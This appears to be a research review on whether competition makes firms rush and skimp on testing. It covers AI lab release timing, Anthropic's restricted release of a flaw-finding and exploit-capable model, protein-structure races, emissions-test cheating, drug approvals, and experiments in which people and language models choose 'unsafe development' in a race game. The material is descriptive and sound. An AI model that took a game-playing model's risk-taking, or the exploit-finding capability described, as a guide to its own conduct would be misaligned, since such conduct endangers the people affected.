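The median frontier release by Anthropic came one week after a rival's. That looks like a reaction, but it rests on only eight releases, and some short waits would happen by chance. Other companies made 22 frontier releases in about 116 weeks. If Anthropic had ignored them and released at random, its median wait since the last one would have been

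ln 2 × 116 / 22 = 3.7 weeks

A median of one week across eight waits means that roughly five of them were a week or less. If Anthropic's timing were random, the chance of at least five waits that short would be about 0.5%, so the pattern seems too strong to be luck.

This result depends on details that the paper does not report, though. Its sales data are weekly. If it also rounds release dates to the week, a recorded wait of one week could really have been almost two, and the chance rises to 7%. The pace of releases also varies, and if Anthropic happened to release mostly when its rivals were releasing twice as often as usual, the chance rises to 44%. Short waits are even more ordinary under a looser definition of a frontier release. If the definition covers every version in the top quarter by capability, releases arrive at 0.54 a week, so a randomly chosen date would typically fall only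 1.3 weeks after the last one.

The dates of all 30 releases would help show whether Anthropic was reacting to rivals. A researcher could shuffle Anthropic's dates within each quarter, keeping the overall pace the same, and count how often the shuffled dates followed rivals' releases as closely as the real ones. The researcher could also compare how long Anthropic took to release a model after a rival did with how long rivals took after Anthropic. If Anthropic was reacting to rivals, the first wait should be short, but the second need not be. If both waits were equally short, a common cause would be more likely, such as new chips that reached every company at the same time.

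If the waits turn out to be reactions to rivals' releases, Anthropic must have had models that were almost ready when those rivals released theirs, because nobody can build a frontier model in a week. This would be evidence that firms hold back working products, as they do in the models of maturation time. But those models end when the first firm releases, so they do not predict how soon a second product follows.

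The monthly game cannot represent a one-week wait. Two releases a week apart fall in the same calendar month about three quarters of the time, but firms never release in the same month in the game's equilibria. If the short waits are real, they count against the game's prediction that firms take turns releasing, with long gaps between releases.

### Do releases come in clusters?

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, predicts the opposite, that rivals release at the same time. In the model, two firms improve their products at the same known rate. The first to release gets a share α of the market and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally.

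Qi argues that both firms release at the earliest date when leading is as good as following later. In the main example, α is 0.7, quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t) and the discount rate is 0.1. The release date is then 0.38, when quality is 32% of its maximum. A firm without a rival would wait until 2.40, when quality is 91% of its maximum.

However, releasing together is not an equilibrium in this example. A firm that releases alone at 0.38 earns 0.21, and so does one that follows at 2.40 with the remaining 30% of the market. If both release at 0.38, each gets half the market and earns only 0.15, so either would earn more by waiting until 2.40. In equilibrium, one firm should release early and the other much later, as Qi finds when one firm develops faster than the other. Clusters of releases would therefore be evidence against the model.

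Qi's main evidence of clustering is from November 2025. Qi writes that four companies released frontier models within six days, but the dates in the paper span twelve. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began to appear on November 12, xAI's Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24.

If four companies release independently and equally often, and together produce frontier versions at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' data, there is about a 3% chance that all four release within some twelve-day span over 116 weeks. The chance is about 40% if versions in the top quarter also count. Qi chose this cluster after seeing the dates, and five companies in three weeks would have looked just as striking, so the chance of finding some impressive coincidence is higher than either figure.

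#### Do firms hurry when competition increases?

Qi predicts that a third or fourth competitor makes every firm release earlier. As evidence, Qi cites OpenAI, which took 29 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 but only 4 months to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Those are just two intervals at one company, and they measure the time between releases, not how long OpenAI tested each model.

Faster research can shorten the intervals between releases without making companies less careful. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. A company whose researchers produce something worth selling every three months instead of every six can release twice as often and still test each model for just as long.

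The arrival of a new rival makes a better test. Qi suggests the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks in January 2025. If competition causes haste, models already finished by then should have had shorter testing periods than earlier ones. Qi says that rival labs scrambled to respond but gives no testing times from before and after. A calm period for comparison is also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues looked for four-week periods in which no comparable rival appeared and found so few that they could not separate the effect of one release from the next. The logarithm of an existing version's revenue share fell by an average of 0.26 in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by 0.24 in the four-week periods without one.

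### The model that Anthropic held back

Outsiders rarely know when a company has finished a model but is not selling it. One exception is Claude Mythos Preview, a flaw-finding model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask when a lab should release an AI model that helps people find, fix and exploit software flaws. The lab can give it to everyone at once, to nobody, or to defenders first and everyone else later. Defenders and attackers then race over each flaw. Defenders have to find it, then write, test and ship a fix, while attackers only have to find it and write a working attack. Each step succeeds with some probability each week, and a better AI model raises that probability.

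Each such step takes an average of one divided by its probability, and the average time for a series of steps is the sum of these. With Mythos Preview, for example, attackers have a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an attack, so they need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks on average. The next table gives the averages for a single flaw, assuming that anyone without Mythos Preview uses Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

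| Who has Mythos Preview | Time for defenders to ship a fix | Time for attackers to build an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Defenders finish first, on average, only if they alone have the new model. Even then they need luck, because users take about nine weeks to install a fix, and attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. This supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start, which was the best choice for this model in 95% of cases in Landolt and colleagues' simulations.

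The length of the head start is much less certain. In the model, the best head start is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks if there is one. Both depend on how much a week's delay costs the lab, a figure Landolt and colleagues chose because they had no data on it. They also estimated the weekly probabilities by having another AI model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts. They say the calculation identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

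In Zhang and colleagues' data, a frontier version's share falls by about 7% a week. If rivals' progress erodes the appeal of an unreleased model just as quickly, a model that launches 24 weeks late would get about a fifth of the share it could have had. The commercial loss may be smaller, since the lab can sell other models in the meantime.

Landolt and colleagues also leave competition between labs for later work. A head start ends as soon as a rival sells an equally good hacking tool to everyone. If every frontier release by a rival did that, and these releases came at the rate of 22 in 116 weeks, a head start would have a 10% chance of lasting 12 weeks and a 1% chance of lasting 24. These figures are too low because most frontier releases would not match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but a lab deciding how long to wait still has to consider what its rivals may soon release.

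Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the Mythos Preview announcement. Defenders seem to have used the time gained by the limited release to find flaws, but these figures don't measure how much harm attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

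The actual length of the restriction on Mythos would not be a clean test either, because the models predict what a lab would choose and cannot predict a date that a government decides. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four companies, reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw the restricted version of Mythos, along with Fable, an AI model it had already released widely.

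### Why dates say so little about hidden information

The firms in Zhang and colleagues' game know exactly how capable each other's products are and how far research has advanced. They do not choose how safe to make a product. Safety is only part of the fixed cost of a release, so a rule that made safety evaluations more expensive would make them release less often. Even if the game had predicted every release date correctly, it would not have shown whether hiding capability or safety effort makes firms more careful.

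To test the hidden-information models, a researcher would need to know when each product was first good enough to sell. Suppose two firms both release in June. One finished its product in May and skipped most of its tests, while the other finished in January and spent five months testing. The first behaved like a reckless firm in the models and the second like a patient one, but a researcher who treated the release date as the completion date would conclude that neither had waited.

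The same mistake affects which firm appears to be ahead. Axios reports a theory from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that by August 2026 Anthropic had trained a second Mythos model and was using it to train a third. If he was right, Anthropic's lead was larger than its released products suggested. More generally, a firm that tests for longer before release will look less capable than it is, so researchers who judge firms by their released products could wrongly conclude that the careful firms are the ones that are behind.

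Even the date of release can be unclear. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the company announced it, and neither date marked a general release. GovAI found two other models in early 2026 that companies offered only to selected users. Dates also differ by region. Among the releases GovAI studied, 11% reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all, mostly because of regulation. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus on the web, although European software developers could use it as soon as American ones. That delay is about ten times the one-week wait that looks like a reaction to rivals, so a study that mixed up regions or types of access could easily create or hide such a pattern.

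Errors in measuring quality also make it hard to decide which releases belong to the frontier. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that interval spans almost twelve weeks of progress, which is longer than the typical model stays in the lead. It overlaps with the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which o3 overtook after 16 days, so o3 may not have been better.

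Epoch AI also takes some scores from developers' own reports. If developers publish inflated scores, some ordinary releases will count as frontier ones. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so the date on which a model took the lead can change years later. Published scores may also be too high for older models. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, a model's published score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so repeated testing can raise it but never lower it. If real scores worked that way, an older model could appear to keep its lead after a better one had arrived.

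Labs' internal records could fill many of these gaps. A researcher would need to know when training ended, when the model first met the company's standard for sale, which safety tests came after that and what the company believed about its rivals at the time. With this information for a few dozen models, the researcher could check whether companies tested for less time when they thought a rival was close, which can't be determined from public release dates.

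## What do races in other industries show?

Structural biology has public records of the kind that AI companies keep private. Structural biologists determine the shapes of proteins, usually by growing a protein into crystals, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Most journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018. Hill and Stein used the archive to test whether competition makes scientists hurry and whether hurried work is worse.

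The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded the finished structure. The time between the two dates is a rough measure of maturation time. Software grades every structure, so teams cannot inflate their own grades. The grades measure how detailed the data is, how well the model fits data the team set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's angles are unrealistic. They do not depend on the protein's importance.

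### Why important work attracts haste

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, doubling a product's value at every stage of testing does not change how long a firm waits. Hill and Stein add an earlier step, in which each scientist decides how much to spend on getting a project started. Scientists spend more on a protein that might lead to a new drug, so a rival is more likely to have started on it too. Neither scientist can see whether the other has started, but both know the odds, so both spend less time on the work. The model therefore predicts that scientists will produce the lowest-quality structures for the most important proteins.

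To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how often other papers would cite each structure in its first three years from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citations, but that is enough to separate promising proteins from unpromising ones. The table compares proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of promise, among 16,215 structures from university and company labs.

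| | Unpromising protein | Difference for a promising one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 6% | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Time from X-ray data to upload | About 1.8 years | 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality grade | Average for its group | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A race here means that the losing team had already uploaded its structure when the winner's became public. This definition leaves out rivals who gave up before uploading.

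Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, which predicts quality well, and the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth. It fell from 0.7 to 0.5 standard deviations when they compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins cannot explain most of it. (The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.)

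Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have less to gain from being first. Their structures are also worse for promising proteins, but by only about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 to competition.

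The 0.4 figure is right only if promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both kinds of lab. It is too high if the genomics groups could avoid the promising proteins that looked most difficult, and too low if those groups themselves care somewhat about being first.

The evidence on time is weaker. Genomics groups produced better structures than other labs, even though they took 0.6 years on average from collecting the data to uploading the structure and other labs took 1.7. Other labs spend much of that time writing a paper, and the archive does not record how long anyone spent growing crystals, the stage where a shortcut may do the most damage.

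#### Does an actual rival make any difference?

Hill and Stein found practically no difference in quality (0.018 standard deviations) between structures that were in a race and structures that were not. The theory predicts this if rivals are hidden, because two scientists who both think there is a 30% chance of a rival will take the same care, even if only one of them has a rival. Teams in races did finish about five months sooner, so some of them may have suspected they had a rival.

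Hill and Stein therefore looked for something that changes the likelihood of a rival without otherwise affecting quality. They used whether the protein is human, since human proteins have more medical uses. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and they estimate that this lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. At that rate, going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by 7 standard deviations, or by 16 if promise is used instead of human origin.

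Neither number is believable as the effect of one rival, probably because the archive counts only races that both teams finished, so a small rise in those races goes with a much larger rise in the fear of having a rival. Hill and Stein also surveyed 309 structural biologists, who put the chance of a rival at 57% for a project bound for a middling journal and 72% for one bound for a top journal. This 15-point gap is about four times the gap between unpromising and promising proteins in races recorded in the archive. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

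In an experiment within the same survey, Hill and Stein told some biologists, chosen at random, that a rival was very unlikely (below a 10% chance) and told the others that one was very likely (above 90%). The first group expected to take 17 months to finish the project, and the second expected to take 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Its score on an index of six checks was 3.4% lower, and the two most demanding checks, repeating the key experiments and running extra ones, were 5% to 10% lower.

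Random assignment rules out harder projects as the explanation. But only about a tenth of the biologists replied, and they reported what they would do rather than what they had done. Some may not have wanted to admit to skipping checks, which could explain why time fell by a third while checks hardly fell. A wider survey, with 8,237 replies from fields ranging from optics to social psychology, gave similar results. Scientists in every field said they would finish sooner with a rival, and quality fell in ten of the eleven groups.

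#### What the haste costs

A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, and other scientists get it sooner. But designing a drug takes finer detail, and about 35% of the structures from university and company labs fall short of the usual standard. A later team usually cannot improve a poor structure without growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch.

Later teams eventually close about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. On average, the best version of a structure appears 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on the definition of a repeat. At $120,000 each, these cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, and other assumptions about the price widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These totals include every repeat as a result of racing,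 although better equipment would have prompted some of them anyway, but they leave out the harm from waiting four years for a structure good enough to design a drug.

Structural biologists once had a custom that when a team announced it had crystallised a protein, other teams left it to finish the work. In Hill and Stein's model, a rule like this lets the first team take as much time as is best for society. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists became secretive. The change was not a designed experiment, and the study does not compare quality before and after it. Still, the history suggests that showing progress can give a team more time if rivals respond by staying out.

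### Fear of a rival who may not exist

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimates how much scientists lose by coming second, using 1,611 races found in the same archive. These races involved about 5% of all projects between 1999 and 2017. In an example from an earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2023), a team in California uploaded a structure on March 27, 2013, and a team in the Netherlands uploaded a nearly identical one a week later. The archive made the Californians' structure public two months before the Dutch team's. The Californians published in *Science* and the Dutch team in a less prominent journal, and the Californians' paper received about 30% more citations over the next five years.

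On average, a losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the two papers' combined citations. The loser is also about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but almost as likely to be published. Better labs might win more races and get more citations anyway, but Hill and Stein control for the differences between labs that they can observe, and the archive contains many cases of little-known labs beating famous ones.

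In most race models, the loser gets nothing, so these results suggest the pressure to hurry should be mild. But scientists respond to what they expect. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine they had just submitted a paper.

| | Biologists' estimate | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
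| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of 16% of citations by the biologists' estimates and 0.6% in the archive's data, so the biologists overestimated the threat by a factor of about 25. Some of them may have been using a broader definition of a rival than the archive's, which requires two teams to finish nearly identical proteins at about the same time. But they were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the races most like the one in the question.

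The maturation condition for secret breakthroughs shows how such mistakes could affect quality. A scientist who loses only a share ℓ of the project's value by coming second should stop when

growth rate of the project's value = h × ℓ + r

where h is the rival's hazard rate and r is the cost of delay for other reasons, such as the next project having to wait. Suppose the value grows as the square root of time, r is 5% a month and the survey's question covers four months. Suppose also that the scientist faces the same threat throughout the project. With the archive's figures, she should work for 9.7 months. With the biologists' estimates, she stops after 5.2, and the quality of her work is 27% lower.

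In the model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists have correct beliefs about their rivals. If real scientists do not, some of the haste that Hill and Stein attribute to competition may come from exaggerated fear of it, and publishing the true odds might reduce that haste even if the number of competitors stayed the same. Secrecy probably helps the fear to last, because a scientist who rushes and publishes first seldom finds out whether anyone was behind her, and so may believe that she won because she rushed when she would have won anyway.

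Companies could make the same mistake about hidden rivals or the opposite one. A firm that underestimated its rivals would test for longer than was most profitable, which might be better for everyone else.

### When customers pay for a false result

A poor protein structure wastes money but rarely hurts anyone directly, and the archive's software makes the grades hard to fake. Vehicle emissions tests in New York State involve both harm and misreporting. The state licenses private garages to test cars for pollution and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages cannot compete on price, so they compete partly by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that loses a driver also loses repair work that may be worth thousands of dollars.

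In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) and compared cars in the same neighbourhood that had the same make, model and age and similar mileage. They estimated the following effects.

| Tests | Rise in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
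|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| At established garages | 0.07 |
| At garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence of cheating, because extra rivals raise the pass rate only for older cars, where cheating is much easier. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks to incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks in cars from 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars.

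Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, have no customers to lose, and they do not become more lenient when other garages are nearby. Luxury car owners are less likely than other drivers to switch garages, so a garage gains less by cheating for them. New garages have to win customers from established ones, and they respond to nearby rivals about four times as strongly.

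Only 7% of cars fail, so an increase of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate means that, with each extra rival, a garage passes a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise fail. The average garage has 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles. If each rival has the same effect, this competition leads to about 10,000 more passes a year across the state.

Competition from very close rivals is not the main reason that garages cheat. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail, though those estimates are for an older exhaust test that was easier to fake. But a garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within five, so the study measures the effect of having a closer rival, not the difference between competition and monopoly.

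Reputation normally gives a firm a reason to be honest, but here it makes the problem worse, because customers want a garage known for being lenient and the people who breathe the exhaust do not choose the garage.

Competition has encouraged misreporting in other markets where the customer gains from it. Bennett and colleagues cite Snyder's (2010) finding that competing liver transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. They also cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that credit ratings rose after a third agency entered a market in which borrowers pay for their own ratings. In the car industry, Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the cars ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports on a study that compared emissions in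 actual use with the strictness of standards and the number of similar cars on sale. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

### Does less checking make a product less safe?

Haste reduces safety only if the checks that firms skip would have prevented harm. Researchers can test this separately from the effects of competition by studying drug approvals, because the regulators who rush them have no competitors.

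Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea together grant almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Regulators seem to want to finish pending work before the new year, and no formal quota explains the surge. US regulators also approve more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving.

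Drugs approved in December have about 20% more reports of side effects in the United States and Europe than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The number of reports per December drug is even higher in years when December's share of approvals is unusually large. December drugs are no more novel than others, so regulators don't seem to be saving the most difficult drugs for last. In the United States, drugs approved in December have more problems than the rest, but drugs due for a decision in December do not, which suggests that companies aren't timing risky applications to arrive during the December rush.

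Cohen and colleagues estimate the deaths as follows:

77 December approvals × 1,200 reports per drug × 20% extra × 7.6% of reports involving a death ≈ 1,400 a year

Other assumptions give up to 9,000. These figures are much less certain than the pattern. A report links a death to a drug without proving that the drug caused it, and popular drugs attract more reports. Controlling for market size, which was possible only for the United States, did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they cannot tell whether the rush did more harm than good.

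Formal deadlines may have similar effects. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that drugs approved just before the American regulator's official deadlines later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. This finding is disputed, and Cohen and colleagues cite Nardinelli and colleagues (2008) and Schick and colleagues (2017) as evidence against a link between formal deadlines and safety problems.

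### When competition makes products safer

Software companies often share a security flaw because their products use the same code or follow the same technical standard. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly companies released updates, called patches, to fix such flaws. Companies patched sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when more companies in other markets had it.

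The second result suggests that companies face other pressures besides losing customers. One company's patch helps attackers, which endangers the customers of every company that has not yet patched. Flaws that affect many companies may also be more serious or get more publicity, which could speed up patches even without competition.

The study concerns repairs after release, so it does not show that competition makes companies test more before they sell. Competition could push a company both to rush out a faulty product and to patch it promptly. The study also measured quality by how fast companies released patches, so it would not detect a patch that was fast but bad.

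Competition can raise or lower quality, even when safety is not at stake. According to Bennett and colleagues, car dealers and supermarkets keep more goods in stock when they have more rivals, while studies of factories and other retailers found the opposite.

### What separates the cases

| | What the people who choose can see | Who bears the harm | What competition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Who was first; the full data only later | Scientists who use or redo the structure | Speeds up work and lowers quality |
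| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | Produces more false passes |
| Security patches | When the patch arrives | Mainly the company's own customers | Speeds up patches |

Making quality visible helps only if people see it in time to reward it. The Protein Data Bank publishes a grade for every structure, but competition lowers those grades anyway. According to Hill and Stein, editors and reviewers get a receipt showing that a team has uploaded its structure but do not see the underlying data until publication, after the journal has decided which paper to print.

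Competition improves safety only when the customers who can see quality also want it. Drivers knowingly choose lenient garages for emissions tests, so publishing each garage's pass rate could make cheating more profitable. Customers with vulnerable software want the patch because they are the ones attackers would rob. Customers can judge what they are getting in both markets, but competition promotes safety in software and undermines it in emissions testing.

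The size of the first-mover advantage also matters, but competitors may rush even when it isn't large. Winners of protein races get only 56% of the two papers' citations. The biologists' estimate of a 59% loss implies that they expect the winner to get 71%, and they act on that belief. Some journals now promise to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival published a similar one a few weeks or months earlier. This promise can reduce haste only if scientists believe it before they decide how long to work on a paper.

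Garages show that competition can also lower standards when nobody gains by being first. A lenient garage can win a customer in any year, so the pressure to cheat does not end when one garage gets ahead. A rule that removed the reward for releasing first would do little to reduce this kind of pressure.

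## What do experiments and the conduct of AI companies show?

Scientists and garage owners face many pressures at once, so it is hard to isolate how competition affects their standards. In a laboratory, researchers can fix the rules of a race and record every choice, although the stakes are small and the players are not firms.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of strangers to act as rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 340 who finished each earned £2 plus up to £5 depending on what happened in the experiment.

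In each round, both players choose at the same time. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so players cannot tell when it will end. The average race should last nine rounds. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each. Players also earn a few points in every round:

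| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses safe | Points if the rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who win or tie face any danger. They may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned in the race, with probability

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

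These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. If both players choose safe development in all nine rounds of a race, each earns 9 + 50 = 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, she wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, she expects

(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.9/9) = 99 points

But if both choose unsafe development in every round, each expects only 7. Players must not know which round is the last, because a player who knew could make her one unsafe choice in that round, when her rival could no longer respond.

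After every round, players saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The only things they did not know were the rival's current choice and when the race would end. The experiment therefore resembles a race between firms that see each other's choices and progress after a short lag, and it does not test what happens when capability is hidden.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after the first round |
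|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task also did not make more unsafe choices in the race.

The 10% group's higher rate is weak evidence that danger matters. The researchers added this group later, and the groups played on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in rates is no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality and the pairing of players.

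#### Copying and catching up

The rival's previous choice predicted people's choices better than their position in the race did. Suppose a player would choose unsafe development half the time when she is level with her rival and both have just chosen safe development. The regression estimates imply that she would choose it 65% of the time if her rival had just chosen unsafe development instead, and 57% of the time if both had chosen safe development but she was a full step behind.

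The second effect gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weak. It is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. It also applies mainly when both players have just chosen safe development. After a player has made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses, and she is slightly more likely to make another if she is ahead. Winners also tended to make more unsafe choices than losers, because unsafe choices put players ahead.

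The evidence for copying is stronger but not conclusive. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would make each player's choices look like a response to the other's. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow for such differences, the estimated effect of the rival's last choice falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance. They had not planned to look for either effect before they saw the data.

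Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many of the unsafe choices were due to competition. The danger also differs from that of a real accident, because a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and losing the race removes the danger completely. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player whose rival always chooses unsafe development earns about 17 points over nine rounds by losing narrowly, but can expect only 7 by tying.

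### When people could not see the rival's progress

An earlier experiment did include people who had no rival, and it hid the rival's progress from those who had one. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, gave 260 students a series of grids, each with 25 covered tiles. Each tile hid one of two colours, and the students had to guess which colour was more common. They could uncover as many tiles as they liked, one per second, before guessing. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

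Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student on the same grids, and earned nothing on a grid if that student had already guessed correctly. They found out whether they had been too slow only after guessing, so they were in much the same position as a firm that does not know whether its rival is about to release.

Suppose six of the first seven tiles are yellow and one is blue. The chance that yellow is more common is then 88%, so a guess earns 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 points on average. If the rival has a 10% chance of guessing correctly in the next second, waiting for another tile is worthwhile only if it raises the value of a guess to 0.76/0.9, or about 0.85 points, which requires a 92% chance of being right. This is the same maturation condition as in the models of secret breakthroughs, where firms wait for months of testing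 instead of tiles.

Tiokhin and Derex found that competition made students uncover fewer tiles and guess wrong more often. They had decided in advance to accept the finding about tiles only if they could be 95% sure that the drop was more than 1.2 tiles, and the result met that standard. In a pilot with 47 people, the average drop was about four tiles.

Apart from the competition itself, students with a rival had less reason to hurry than students playing alone. They played a fixed number of grids however long they took, while students playing alone could reach more grids by guessing quickly. The fear of being beaten seems to have outweighed this difference.

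In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before they could uncover each tile. Competition might have led them to work faster instead of settling for less evidence, but the results were inconclusive. The experiment also had no group that could watch the rival's progress, so it shows that people hurry when a rival is hidden, but not whether they would hurry more or less if they could see the rival's progress.

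### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed. Each of seven models played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table compares six of them with the people in the original experiment. (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the seventh, fell between the other two Gemini models.)

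| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Most models stuck to a narrow range of behaviour, while people differed widely from each other. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play across the races, and some people played each one. GPT-5-nano followed three cautious patterns in 95% of its races. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception among the models, as about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

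One would expect less variety from a model, because 60 turns by one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 people playing once. An extreme policy also isn't necessarily reckless. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to a theoretical benchmark in which strategies that earn more points become more common, and players choose unsafe development 99% of the time at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest. People hardly distinguished between the two, choosing unsafe development 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% at the highest.

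Playing against a copy also limits what the experiment can show about falling behind, because two copies that always make the same choice stay level throughout. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that players who are behind take more risks. But when the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when it was in front (63%) than when it was last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this is again because unsafe choices put a player in front.

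The instructions affected the models' choices far more than anything that happened in the race. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model may also choose sensibly without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a choice changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter stood for which word. The larger models may understand the race better, but Pham and colleagues do not report the same test for them.

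Neither version of the race measures how carefully a real firm tests its products. A firm's decisions involve engineers, lawyers and managers who may disagree, its accidents hurt other people, and its rivals cannot see its accumulated risk on a screen. Claude's cautious choices in a game also don't show how careful Anthropic is when it releases Claude.

### Have AI companies cut their testing time?

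Evidence about companies' conduct may concern their safety effort, their stated policies or how safely their products behave. Any of the three can improve while another gets worse.

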